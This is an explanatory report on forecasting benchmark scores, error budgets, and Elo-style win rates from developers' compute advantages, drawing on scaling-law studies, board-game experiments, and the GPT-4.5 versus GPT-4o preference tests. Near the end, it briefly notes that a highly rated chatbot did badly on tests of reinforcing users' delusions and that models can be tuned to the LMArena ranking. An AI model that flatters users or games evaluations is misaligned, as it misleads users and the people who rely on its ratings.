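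An error in the compute exponent does not cancel, because the exponent determines how much loss the extra compute removes. With the original Chinchilla constants as printed, tenfold compute lowers loss by 0.046 nats instead of 0.032. On the same benchmark curve, this is 1.44 units of log-odds, so the stronger developer's model scores 81% and the gap grows from 23 points to about 31. With the unrounded constants, the gap is about 29 points. For threefold compute, the printed constants raise the gap from 13 points to 18.

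This calculation assumes that the benchmark fit uses directly measured losses. Gundlach and colleagues had to infer theirs from the Chinchilla law, which makes the effect smaller. If a law spreads the models further apart in loss, the fitted benchmark curve becomes less steep because the scores haven't changed. The shallower curve then offsets the larger loss gap that the same law predicts.

The offset would be exact if the models in the fit used the same compute as the two developers, but otherwise some error remains. Suppose the curve is fit to models trained with between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. In that range, the loss gap is 16% larger under the unrounded original law than under the re-fit, while at the developers' own scale it is 36% larger. Switching laws then moves the predicted gap from 23 points to about 26 instead of 29.

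Differences in recipe or data also don't cancel, and developers that train on different text may have different loss floors. If such a difference raises the weaker developer's loss by 0.01 nats, its score falls from 50% to 42%, and the benchmark gap grows by 8 percentage points.

### Seeds, test questions and an error budget

Even a perfect forecast of the average result would miss the score of a particular model. Training the same model again with a different random seed, which changes its starting parameters or the order of its data, gives a slightly different score. Scores also vary within a single run. Heineman and colleagues found that the ARC-Challenge score of a model with 1 billion parameters varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Seed noise is more harmful in the small runs used to fit a scaling law, because extrapolation magnifies it. That is why the hinted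 forecasts for the Delphi models were much worse when they used only the original runs.

The number of test questions adds another error. If a model has a probability p of answering each of n similar questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p·(1 − p) ÷ n)

If two models score 50% and 73%, the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points with GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, 3.0 points with OpenBookQA's 500, and 0.6 points with MMLU's 14,042. These figures are correct if the two models' answers are independent. In practice, the same questions are usually hard for both models, so comparing their answers question by question makes the error smaller.

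Sampling error from the limited number of test questions is too small to explain the worst ladder forecasts. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so one model's score has a standard error of 1.4 points, but the forecast missed by 10 points. The MMLU forecast missed by 0.6 points, which is not much larger than the standard error of 0.4.

The following illustrative budget uses assumed error sizes, chosen to be plausible given the cases above. The weaker developer has a measured score of 50%, and the predicted gap is 13 points if the stronger developer has three times as much compute and 23 points if it has ten times as much. Each effect is given as one standard deviation, in percentage points.

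| Source of error | Assumed size | Effect with 3× compute | Effect with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap from the scaling law | 20% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Steepness of the benchmark curve | 15% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Seed noise | 1 point per model | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Test size | 1,000 questions | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| **Total, same recipe** | | **4.0** | **5.5** |
| Difference in recipe or data | 0.01 nats | 7.3 | 6.2 |
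| **Total, different recipes** | | **8.4** | **8.3** |

Each total is the square root of the sum of the squared rows, which treats the rows as independent. With the same recipe, both advantages are clearly larger than the noise. With different recipes, the 95% range for the tenfold gap is about 7 to 39 points, and the range for the threefold gap includes zero. A difference of 0.01 nats is only as large as the weaker developer's gain from 1.9 times its compute, and real rivals can easily differ by more. Someone comparing two companies would therefore learn more from evidence about their recipes than from a longer test.

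### Predicting quantiles and using other signals

Several methods from 2026 predict a range instead of a single score, or replace average loss with something more informative. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* introduced NeuNeu, a small neural network trained on 144 published training runs to predict how scores develop. It uses the scores from the first part of a new run, and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens in a test text, to predict five quantiles of each later score. One of these, for example, is the value that the score has a 10% chance of falling below.

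After seeing the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. The logistic method had an advantage because it was given the true loss at each later checkpoint. The range between NeuNeu's 10% and 90% quantiles contained 77.6% of the actual scores, close to the intended 80%. In predicting which of two runs would finish with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic method 63.7%.

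About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible predictor that takes the earlier scores as input, and only 10% from the token probabilities. Each logistic curve also had to fit models trained on 24 different datasets, which is harder than fitting models trained with a single recipe, as the OLMo ladder's curves did. NeuNeu works well for deciding whether to continue a run, but it can't forecast a model's scores before training starts.

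Zhang and colleagues' upper boundary is also a quantile, but it describes what good developers achieve rather than the uncertainty about one model. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models scoring below boundaries fitted to the previous period was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

Other methods change what the forecaster measures. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models a worked solution and recorded how well they predicted each token. One of their 80 measures is how often the solution's next token is among the five tokens the model considers most likely, with more weight on common tokens. A model too weak to solve a problem may still predict the solution's tokens well, so these measures can show progress while benchmark scores are still close to what guessing would produce.

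For OLMo 3 7B, Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points when they predicted from their measures, 5.9 from general text loss and 5.5 from compute. Their measures gave the best predictions on only five of the ten benchmarks, but avoided the largest errors.

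They also tested models from different developers, where loss is least reliable because the training recipes differ. On benchmarks held out from the fit, combinations of their measures ranked 18 reasoning models with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for general text loss. Such rankings help establish which models are ahead, but not by how many points.

Two further methods reduce noise in the test. *Item Response Scaling Laws* estimates each model's ability without using loss, and this ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. After calibration on many models, the method selects the most informative questions for each new model. With 50 questions per benchmark, it compared models about as reliably as the traditional approach or better. *Hinted Scaling Laws* found that hints spread out the scores of models that otherwise all score close to zero. On AIME, one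 attempt per problem with hints ranked such models about as accurately as five attempts without hints.

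## Lourie and colleagues' 2025 study: tasks that did not scale predictably

The error estimates for the OLMo ladder assume that a benchmark score follows a smooth curve as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this is true. They found a close fit to a simple law on 18 of 46 tasks (39%).

### The models and the test

The researchers trained no models themselves. Most of their evidence came from models that Gadre and colleagues had trained to study over-training, along with those models' scores on 46 tasks from sources such as HellaSwag, BoolQ and BIG-Bench.

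A second set of results came from DataDecide, a 2025 project by Magnusson and colleagues that compares training datasets. The researchers took 200 checkpoints from it, covering five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training datasets and eight points in training. They measured each checkpoint's loss on C4, the collection of web text, so they could plot both sets of models on the same axis.

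A task counted as predictable if its score closely followed

score = a·e^(c·L) + b

where L is the loss on a validation text (held-out text used to compare models) and a, b and c are constants. Plotted against e^(c·L) instead of L, the scores form a straight line, which is easy to extend. Suppose c is −1 and a model scores 30% at a loss of 3.0 and 35% at 2.5. The line then predicts 43% at a loss of 2.0.

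This law has the same shape as the lower part of a logistic curve, where scores are just starting to rise. It has no upper bend, so a task that follows a full S-shaped curve fails the test, even though the two-step method uses such a curve. The 39% figure therefore measures how often straight-line laws fit, and it somewhat understates how well the two-step method would do.

The paper's text gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so the count depends partly on judgement. Patel and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably. Their claim goes beyond the study, which tested how well the law fit existing results, though a law that does not fit those results is a poor basis for extrapolation.

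### How the other 28 tasks behaved

Lourie and colleagues sorted the remaining tasks into five classes. Each causes a different problem for someone predicting the gap between two developers:

| Class | What happens to the score as loss falls | Effect on a predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse | The developer with the lower loss scores lower |
| Non-monotonic | It changes direction | The sign depends on where the two models are |
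| Noisy | It improves with a lot of scatter | Small gaps disappear in the noise |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern | The loss gap says nothing about the scores |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then rises suddenly | The gap is tiny or very large, depending on whether the rise falls between the two models |

The same task can fall into different classes in different sets of results. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' results and DataDecide, three behaved noticeably differently. CommonsenseQA was non-monotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide. BoolQ showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but not in DataDecide, apparently because DataDecide's models covered a narrower range of losses. MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed.

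The two projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples in those prompts. They also differed in whether the model saw the answer options, and Gadre and colleagues' version of CommonsenseQA had fewer options. So a curve fitted to one developer's published scores may not suit another's, even if the benchmark has the same name.

Some irregular behaviour can come from mistakes. The testing software that Gadre and colleagues used had wrong answers in its key for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

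### Changing the text used to measure loss

Researchers comparing models trained on different data have to choose a common validation text, and Lourie and colleagues show that this choice can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes computer code. They tested the models on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible ending for a short passage, and CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage. They plotted the scores against the models' loss on C4 and then against their loss on text in 100 programming languages.

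| Benchmark | Plotted against loss on web text | Plotted against loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two training datasets look equal | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models' actual scores are the same in both columns. What changes is how well each model seems to do for its loss.

The likely reason is that C4 contains little code. Suppose two models, one trained on C4 and the other on RedPajama, both have a loss of 3.0 on web text and score 50% on HellaSwag, but the C4 model's loss on code is 2.4 and the RedPajama model's is 1.6. At equal loss on web text, the two datasets look equally good. The C4 model would need far more training to bring its loss on code down to 1.6, and by then it might score 65% on HellaSwag. C4 therefore looks 15 points better at equal loss on code, but only because training on RedPajama makes a model better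 at predicting code.

A forecaster who fitted the curve to C4 models and then applied it to a RedPajama model's loss on code would predict a score of 65% when the model actually scores 50%. If a rival developer's C4 model scored 55%, the forecast would wrongly put the RedPajama model's developer ahead.

### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

Breakthroughs have received the most attention, usually as "emergent abilities". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that they come from the researcher's choice of metric, since all-or-nothing scoring can make steady gains look sudden. Small tests add to the effect. A model that can solve 0.5% of problems will solve none out of 100 about 61% of the time, so it seems to have no ability.

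Metrics that give partial credit remove many of these jumps, but not all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small models on adding longer numbers than the ones they had trained on, and replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Models that differed only in their random seed still fell into two separate groups. Two developers with the same compute and recipe could therefore get very different results on such a task by chance.

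A smoother metric can also be useless for forecasting. On a word-unscrambling task, one suggested replacement for exact matching counts the tokens a model would have to change to reach the right answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this measure improved steadily at first, then levelled off, and correlated poorly with exact matching. An accurate forecast of it would therefore be of little help in predicting how many words a model could unscramble.

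For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. For example, one model might always give option A a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each, while another gives every option 25%. If the right answers are evenly spread, both get 25% of questions right, but their Brier scores are 1.02 and 0.75, so a model that moved from the first set of probabilities to the second would appear to improve.

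*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden gains but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and in models' internal representations. Even where the choice of metric explains a jump, the jump may matter in practice. For example, someone who needs a whole program to work gets little from a model that writes 95% of it correctly.

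### Probability on the wrong answers

A different problem affects multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, the 2024 paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, traces how a score on such a test comes from a model's probabilities:

1. The model gives the right answer a probability, out of everything it could write next. This sets the task loss.
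2. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share.
3. The model gets the mark if the right answer has the largest share.

The researchers measured how closely each of these quantities followed training compute for each question in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Only about 40% had a correlation that high between compute and the right answer's share. The final mark followed compute even less closely.

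Most of the damage happens in the second step, where the wrong answers enter the calculation. A question with four options shows how. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the options take up all of the model's probability:

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answers | Loss on right answer (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.92 | Right |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60, 0, 0 | 0.92 | Wrong |
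| C | 0.45 | 0.50, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.80 | Wrong |

Models A and B have the same loss but different results. Model C has a lower loss than model A but gets the question wrong.

The model always picks the right answer if that answer's share of the probability is above 50%, and never does if the share is below 25%. In between, at losses from 0.69 to 1.39 nats, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. The uncertainty is greater in a real test because the listed options usually receive only a small part of the total probability.

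These effects need not cancel over a whole test. Suppose the weaker developer's model behaves like model A on 60% of the questions and like model B on the other 40%. It scores 60%, with an average loss of 0.92. The stronger developer's model gives every right answer a probability of 0.45. On half the questions it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other answers, so it answers correctly, and on the other half it behaves like model C. Its average loss is 0.12 nats lower, but it scores 50%.

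Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain why averaging does not help. The model loses a mark when a wrong option becomes more probable than the right one, but it gains no mark to offset this when another wrong option becomes less probable on a question it was already getting right.

They also found that the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. This makes sense if a model first learns what kind of answer fits a question and only later learns which one is correct. It might be possible to forecast every wrong option on every question separately, but those forecasts could be very inaccurate, because the probability on the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right one.

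### Conditions under which scores are more predictable

Five months later, Apple's researchers got much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* with a law that relates scores directly to compute. For this law, they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and left out scores close to what guessing would produce. They say the results depend on the mixture of training data.

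These choices probably explain much of the disagreement. Gadre and colleagues varied the ratio of tokens to parameters, and many of their models were small enough to be guessing on hard tasks. Leaving out scores near chance removes many of the results that would look trendless. But it also makes the law less useful to forecasters, who often want to know when a model will start to succeed at something that smaller models cannot do. When the Apple team trained only on C4, scores were more than 10 points above chance on just eight of the twelve benchmarks, and the law fit those eight well.

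Gadre and colleagues found that averages over many tasks are also steadier than single scores. If forecasts for 46 tasks each had an independent error of 8 points, the error in their average would be only 1.2 points. But the errors are not independent if one developer's training data raises or lowers scores on many tasks at once.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful condition for comparing developers. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on general text relates to task loss. They changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could process at once or the optimiser settings made almost no difference. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network with a very different design, also made almost no difference, and a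 new tokenizer had only a small effect. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

Loss therefore tracks ability quite closely among models trained on the same data. How badly it can fail otherwise is clear from three of their transformers, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. All three used about 2×10^19 FLOP. The first was trained on FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational value, and the second on the parts of the Pile that are free of copyright restrictions. The validation loss is an average over five kinds of general text, and the other columns are task losses, so lower is better throughout:

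| Training data | Validation loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 5.26 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 5.55 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.63 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

With equal compute, the model trained on the Pile had the lowest validation loss but did worse than the FineWeb-Edu model on all five benchmarks. By the re-fitted Chinchilla law, its lead of 0.17 in validation loss is about as large as the gain from tripling compute at this scale. Someone who saw only the validation losses could therefore wrongly conclude that its developer had three times the compute and would lead on benchmarks.

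This is partly because the Pile was one of the five validation texts, and each model did best on the kind of text it was trained on. But the ranking also varied across texts that none of the models had trained on. The FineWeb-Edu model ranked first on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, and last on SlimPajama, another large collection.

Averaging over benchmarks can hide differences too. The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models had the same validation loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model had a much lower average task loss. MMLU alone accounts for 83% of that difference, and the C4 model was better on HellaSwag and PIQA. With a different choice of benchmarks, the C4 model could have had the better average.

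Even when the data is the same, architectures can differ in how validation loss maps to task loss. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a validation loss 0.05 higher than the transformer's, but an average task loss 0.16 lower. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the data, but large compared with the 0.032 nats that the tenfold compute advantage is worth in the running example. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss, not accuracy. Their curve fit the ARC-Challenge loss well even for a Mamba model that never did better than guessing on that benchmark, so their result does not remove the problem of the probability models assign to wrong answers.

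### Where the dispute stands

Lourie and colleagues cautioned that their 2025 result relied on two earlier projects, which could share unnoticed biases. They described scaling laws as unreliable under current practice, but thought that better methods of measuring and fitting might help, much as training neural networks was once difficult and later became routine.

In 2026, Lourie and a different team published *Small-Scale Experiments*, the study that found careful tuning to be so important for fitting loss. They accept that loss captures a model's abilities when the training data stays fixed, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. They tested this with two transformer designs that place their normalisation layers differently, and on several benchmarks both designs followed the same trend from loss to accuracy. A researcher who only wants to improve a model's design can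 therefore rely on loss, because a design that needs less compute to reach any given loss also needs less compute to reach the abilities that go with it.

They do not extend this to changes in data, which they say break the link between loss and ability. They still consider benchmark laws unreliable, and note that better metrics reduce the irregularities without removing them. So the two sides now largely agree that forecasts need a fixed data mixture, but they still disagree about how many tasks are predictable with the mixture fixed.

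### Two developers with different data

Competing models are trained on different data mixtures, and the evidence suggests that loss predicts benchmark scores poorly in such comparisons. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, logistic curves given the true losses still made errors about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on repeat runs with a new random seed. Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between general text loss and the scores of 18 reasoning models. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the model with the better loss has the better score in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in post-training partly explain the low correlation.

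With different data, a forecast can therefore name the wrong leader as well as get the size of the lead wrong. The running example gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose the difference in data is equally likely to help either developer on a given benchmark, and express its effect as the change in loss that would move the score by the same amount. If this effect is normally distributed and there are no other errors, the chance that the developer with less compute scores higher is:

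| Typical effect of the data difference (standard deviation, nats) | With 3× compute | With 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 29% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 38% |

Nobody has measured which row applies to leading developers. Their training texts are probably more alike than those of the small models above, which would make the upper rows a better fit for general knowledge. The last row may be closer for a specialised subject if one developer has collected much more text about it than the others.

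A forecaster can avoid much of this risk by using a separate curve for each developer. If each has a recent model with a measured score on the benchmark, those scores already reflect the difference in data. The forecaster then needs the scaling law only to estimate how much each developer's score would change with more compute.

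## Hex and chatbot comparisons: compute advantages as win rates

A benchmark compares two models indirectly, through their separate scores. A more direct way to measure a compute advantage is to have the models compete and count how often each wins. The rules decide the winner in a board game, while for chatbots, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Researchers usually report both kinds of result as Elo ratings, a scale from chess.

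### From ratings to odds

A single Elo rating means nothing alone. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Without draws, the expected score is simply the win rate:

| Rating difference | Win rate | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
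| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 500 | 95% | 18 to 1 |

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength S. Player 1 beats player 2 with probability

S₁ ÷ (S₁ + S₂)

Fogelson and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength, S, and a single draw picks the winner. Player 1's odds of beating player 2 are therefore S₁/S₂. An Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ S, so every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten.

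Suppose a player's rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and that the stronger developer has r times the weaker one's compute.

1. The stronger developer's rating is c·log₁₀ r points higher.
2. Its odds of winning are 10^(c·log₁₀ r ÷ 400).
3. Since 10^(log₁₀ r) = r, the odds simplify to

   odds = r^k, with k = c/400

4. The win rate is r^k ÷ (1 + r^k).

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) pointed out this equivalence, which earlier researchers had often missed because a power law in strength looks like a straight line in Elo. As with reducible loss, only the ratio of compute matters, not the starting level. If k is 1, a developer with ten times the compute has ten times the strength. Strength can keep growing even as the win rate approaches its limit of 100%.

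### Board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the effect of compute in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of stones. One player always succeeds, so there are no draws. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had each pair play 1,024 matches. The models used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and learns only by playing against itself.

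Ratings rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. A given amount of compute produced a weaker player on a larger board, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this slope was the same for every board size. Board size therefore affected Elo much as over-training affects loss, changing the level but not the benefit of extra compute.

Jones also gave a simple rule that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Those two-to-one odds imply that k is 1, or 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. The measured slope is slightly steeper, at 500 points, which implies that k is 1.25 and the win rate is 70%. Neumann and Gros put k at about 1.3 for the same results.

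Neumann and Gros ran their own experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes, repeated each run with six random seeds, and computed ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games k was 0.55, less than half the value for Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games, but it may also come from the networks, since Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider. If the networks matter, k would depend on the training recipe as well as the game.

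The straight line continued almost to perfect play and then flattened. Once two developers' agents both play perfectly, extra compute gives no advantage, however large the ratio. Neumann and Gros also found that the networks' loss on positions labelled by a game-solving program predicted these trends poorly. For these games, predicting loss first and converting it to playing strength would have worked worse than fitting strength directly to compute.

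Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied Elo ratings to single-player video games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026). They trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. They then had two agents play the same computer-generated level and counted the higher score as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax.

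Those slopes give the following win rates, next to the ones for board games:

| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | k | Win rate with 2× compute | With 3× | With 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, measured slope | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Hex, two-in-three rule | 400 | 1.00 | 67% | 75% | 91% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% | 65% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 65% | 78% |

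Zheng and colleagues also tested how well the trend extrapolates. They fitted it to agents trained with 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, the forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points of win rate, too high in one game and too low in the other. At 10^19 FLOP, both forecasts were about 80 Elo points too high, so an agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one 61% of the time. A law fitted to the agents' average scores extrapolated much worse.

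An error of 80 points is about a third of what tenfold compute was predicted to add. In Craftax the trend may already have been flattening, since the last tenfold increase in compute raised the best rating by only about 100 points instead of 224. The choice of model size is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Each of the largest agents used a single size chosen by a scaling law, and another size might have done better, but at 10^18 FLOP choosing the size this way had lowered the rating by only 8 points in Starpilot and 25 in Craftax.

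### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to those of GPT-4o, an earlier and much cheaper model, on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories, which DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* labels creative, professional and everyday use.

To calculate k we also need the compute ratio, which OpenAI has not published. The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) says the model improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times, which could mean the amount of compute or how well OpenAI used it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to GPT-4.5, wrote that it had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes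 OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, on "aiming for another 10x jump".

Hardware estimates are consistent with this figure but don't narrow it down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip averaged 4×10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its maximum speed, the total would be between 1.2×10^26 and 5.7×10^26 FLOP. That is 6 to 27 times the 2.1×10^25 FLOP estimated for GPT-4, although pairing the two low estimates and the two high estimates makes the range too wide.

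All these figures compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4, whereas the testers compared it with GPT-4o. OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4o used, so the table gives k for two possible ratios:

| Type of query | Preferred GPT-4.5 | Elo lead | k if GPT-4.5 had 10× the compute | k if it had 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 56.8% | 48 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Everyday | 57.0% | 49 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Professional | 63.2% | 94 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

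With a tenfold ratio, k for everyday queries is about a tenth of the value for Hex. A Hex player would need only about 25% more compute than its opponent to win 57% of its games. If these values of k applied to the running example, people would prefer the stronger developer's answers 57% to 63% of the time if it had ten times the compute, and 53% to 56% if it had three times.

These numbers are much less reliable than the ones for games. OpenAI does not give the number of comparisons. If it was 1,000, the 95% range for a rate of 57% would be 54% to 60%, or 27 to 71 Elo points. The two models also differ in more than compute. OpenAI says it changed the data, architecture and optimisation methods, and used new post-training techniques to make conversation more natural. If these changes produced part of the lead, the table overstates what compute contributed. But GPT-4o had better methods than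 the original GPT-4, so GPT-4.5's lead over the original would probably have been larger.

The result also depended on who was voting. Willison reports that GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 in four of the five rounds of Karpathy's informal online poll. But Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4.5 took the lead in many categories of the largest public chatbot ranking. Fortune (2025) put GPT-4.5's price at 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o.

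### Why chatbot comparisons are closer

A game combines many decisions into one result, which magnifies a small advantage. A player with a 57% chance of winning each independent round wins a best-of-25 match about 76% of the time, so a lead of 49 Elo points per round becomes a lead of 200 per match. Real games are not a series of independent rounds, but a stronger player still gets many chances to use its advantage, whereas a person comparing chatbots often judges a single pair of answers.

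Many prompts also fail to separate the models, because both answer them well or both fail. GPQA, the science test, gives an idea of how much this matters. OpenAI reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-4.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4o. After correcting for guessing, that is almost one unit of log-odds, about as much as tenfold compute added in the lower half of the benchmark's curve. Now treat each question as a contest. A right answer beats a wrong one, and if both models are right or both are wrong, each gets half a point. The better model's expected score is then

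50% + half the difference between the two benchmark scores

which is only 59% for GPT-4.5. So an 18-point lead on a difficult test is worth about as much, in win-rate terms, as the modest preferences of OpenAI's testers. On easier questions, where the models scored 96% and 90%, the better one would win just 53%.

A mix of easy and difficult prompts also breaks the rule that odds are a power of the compute ratio. Suppose that only 16% of prompts reveal which model is better, that the model with ten times the compute wins 95% of those, as in Hex, and that people choose at random on the rest. The overall win rate is then 57%. At a compute ratio of a hundred, the power law with k = 0.12 would predict a win rate of 64%, but the real rate could not exceed 58%, because random choices would still decide 84% of the prompts. An exponent estimated from one pair of chatbots should therefore not be used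 for much larger compute ratios or for a different set of prompts.

### What else affects a preference rating

Most public evidence on people's preferences comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two randomly chosen models, and then picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad (*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, 2025). The ratings in that study came from almost 3.9 million comparisons.

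Ties make up 30% to 40% of LMArena-style comparisons, according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). The usual approach counts a tie as half a win for each model, which narrows the rating gaps between models. If one model wins two thirds of the comparisons that have a winner and 35% of all comparisons are ties, its lead falls from 120 Elo points to about 76. The study found that ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy prompts and on prompts with highly objective answers. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions by 1% to 3%. Ties therefore often depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally good.

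Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) modelled ties explicitly in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. In one standard model they built on, the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of strengths, however common ties are. They found that a single setting for the frequency of ties fitted the Arena data poorly, with errors above 10%, and that letting that setting vary between pairs of chatbots reduced the error about a hundredfold.

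OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it counted ties, and this could change the result considerably. If 57% of testers preferred GPT-4.5, 23% preferred GPT-4o and 20% had no preference, counting ties as half-wins would give GPT-4.5 a lead of 123 Elo points instead of 49.

People may also respond to length and style. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sympathetic sentences and asks whether the user wants to talk, while GPT-4o gives a numbered list of six suggestions. A tester's choice between these replies may have little to do with either model's knowledge. LMArena now has a statistical adjustment, called style control, for features such as length and formatting, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* shows that LMArena's default text ranking used it in October 2026. But if a stronger model's answers are longer because they contain more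 useful information, style control removes part of a real advantage.

A more serious worry is that people reward answers that merely sound convincing. The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring* points to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was rated 1,455, 71 points above the 1,384 expected from its release date, and did badly on tests of whether models reinforce users' delusions. A few such models are weak evidence, because a high rating can have many causes. But the unexplained 71 points are more than GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o on everyday queries.

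Developers can also adapt their models to the prompts and answer formats popular on LMArena, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. LMArena visitors' prompts may also be quite unlike the work a particular customer needs done.

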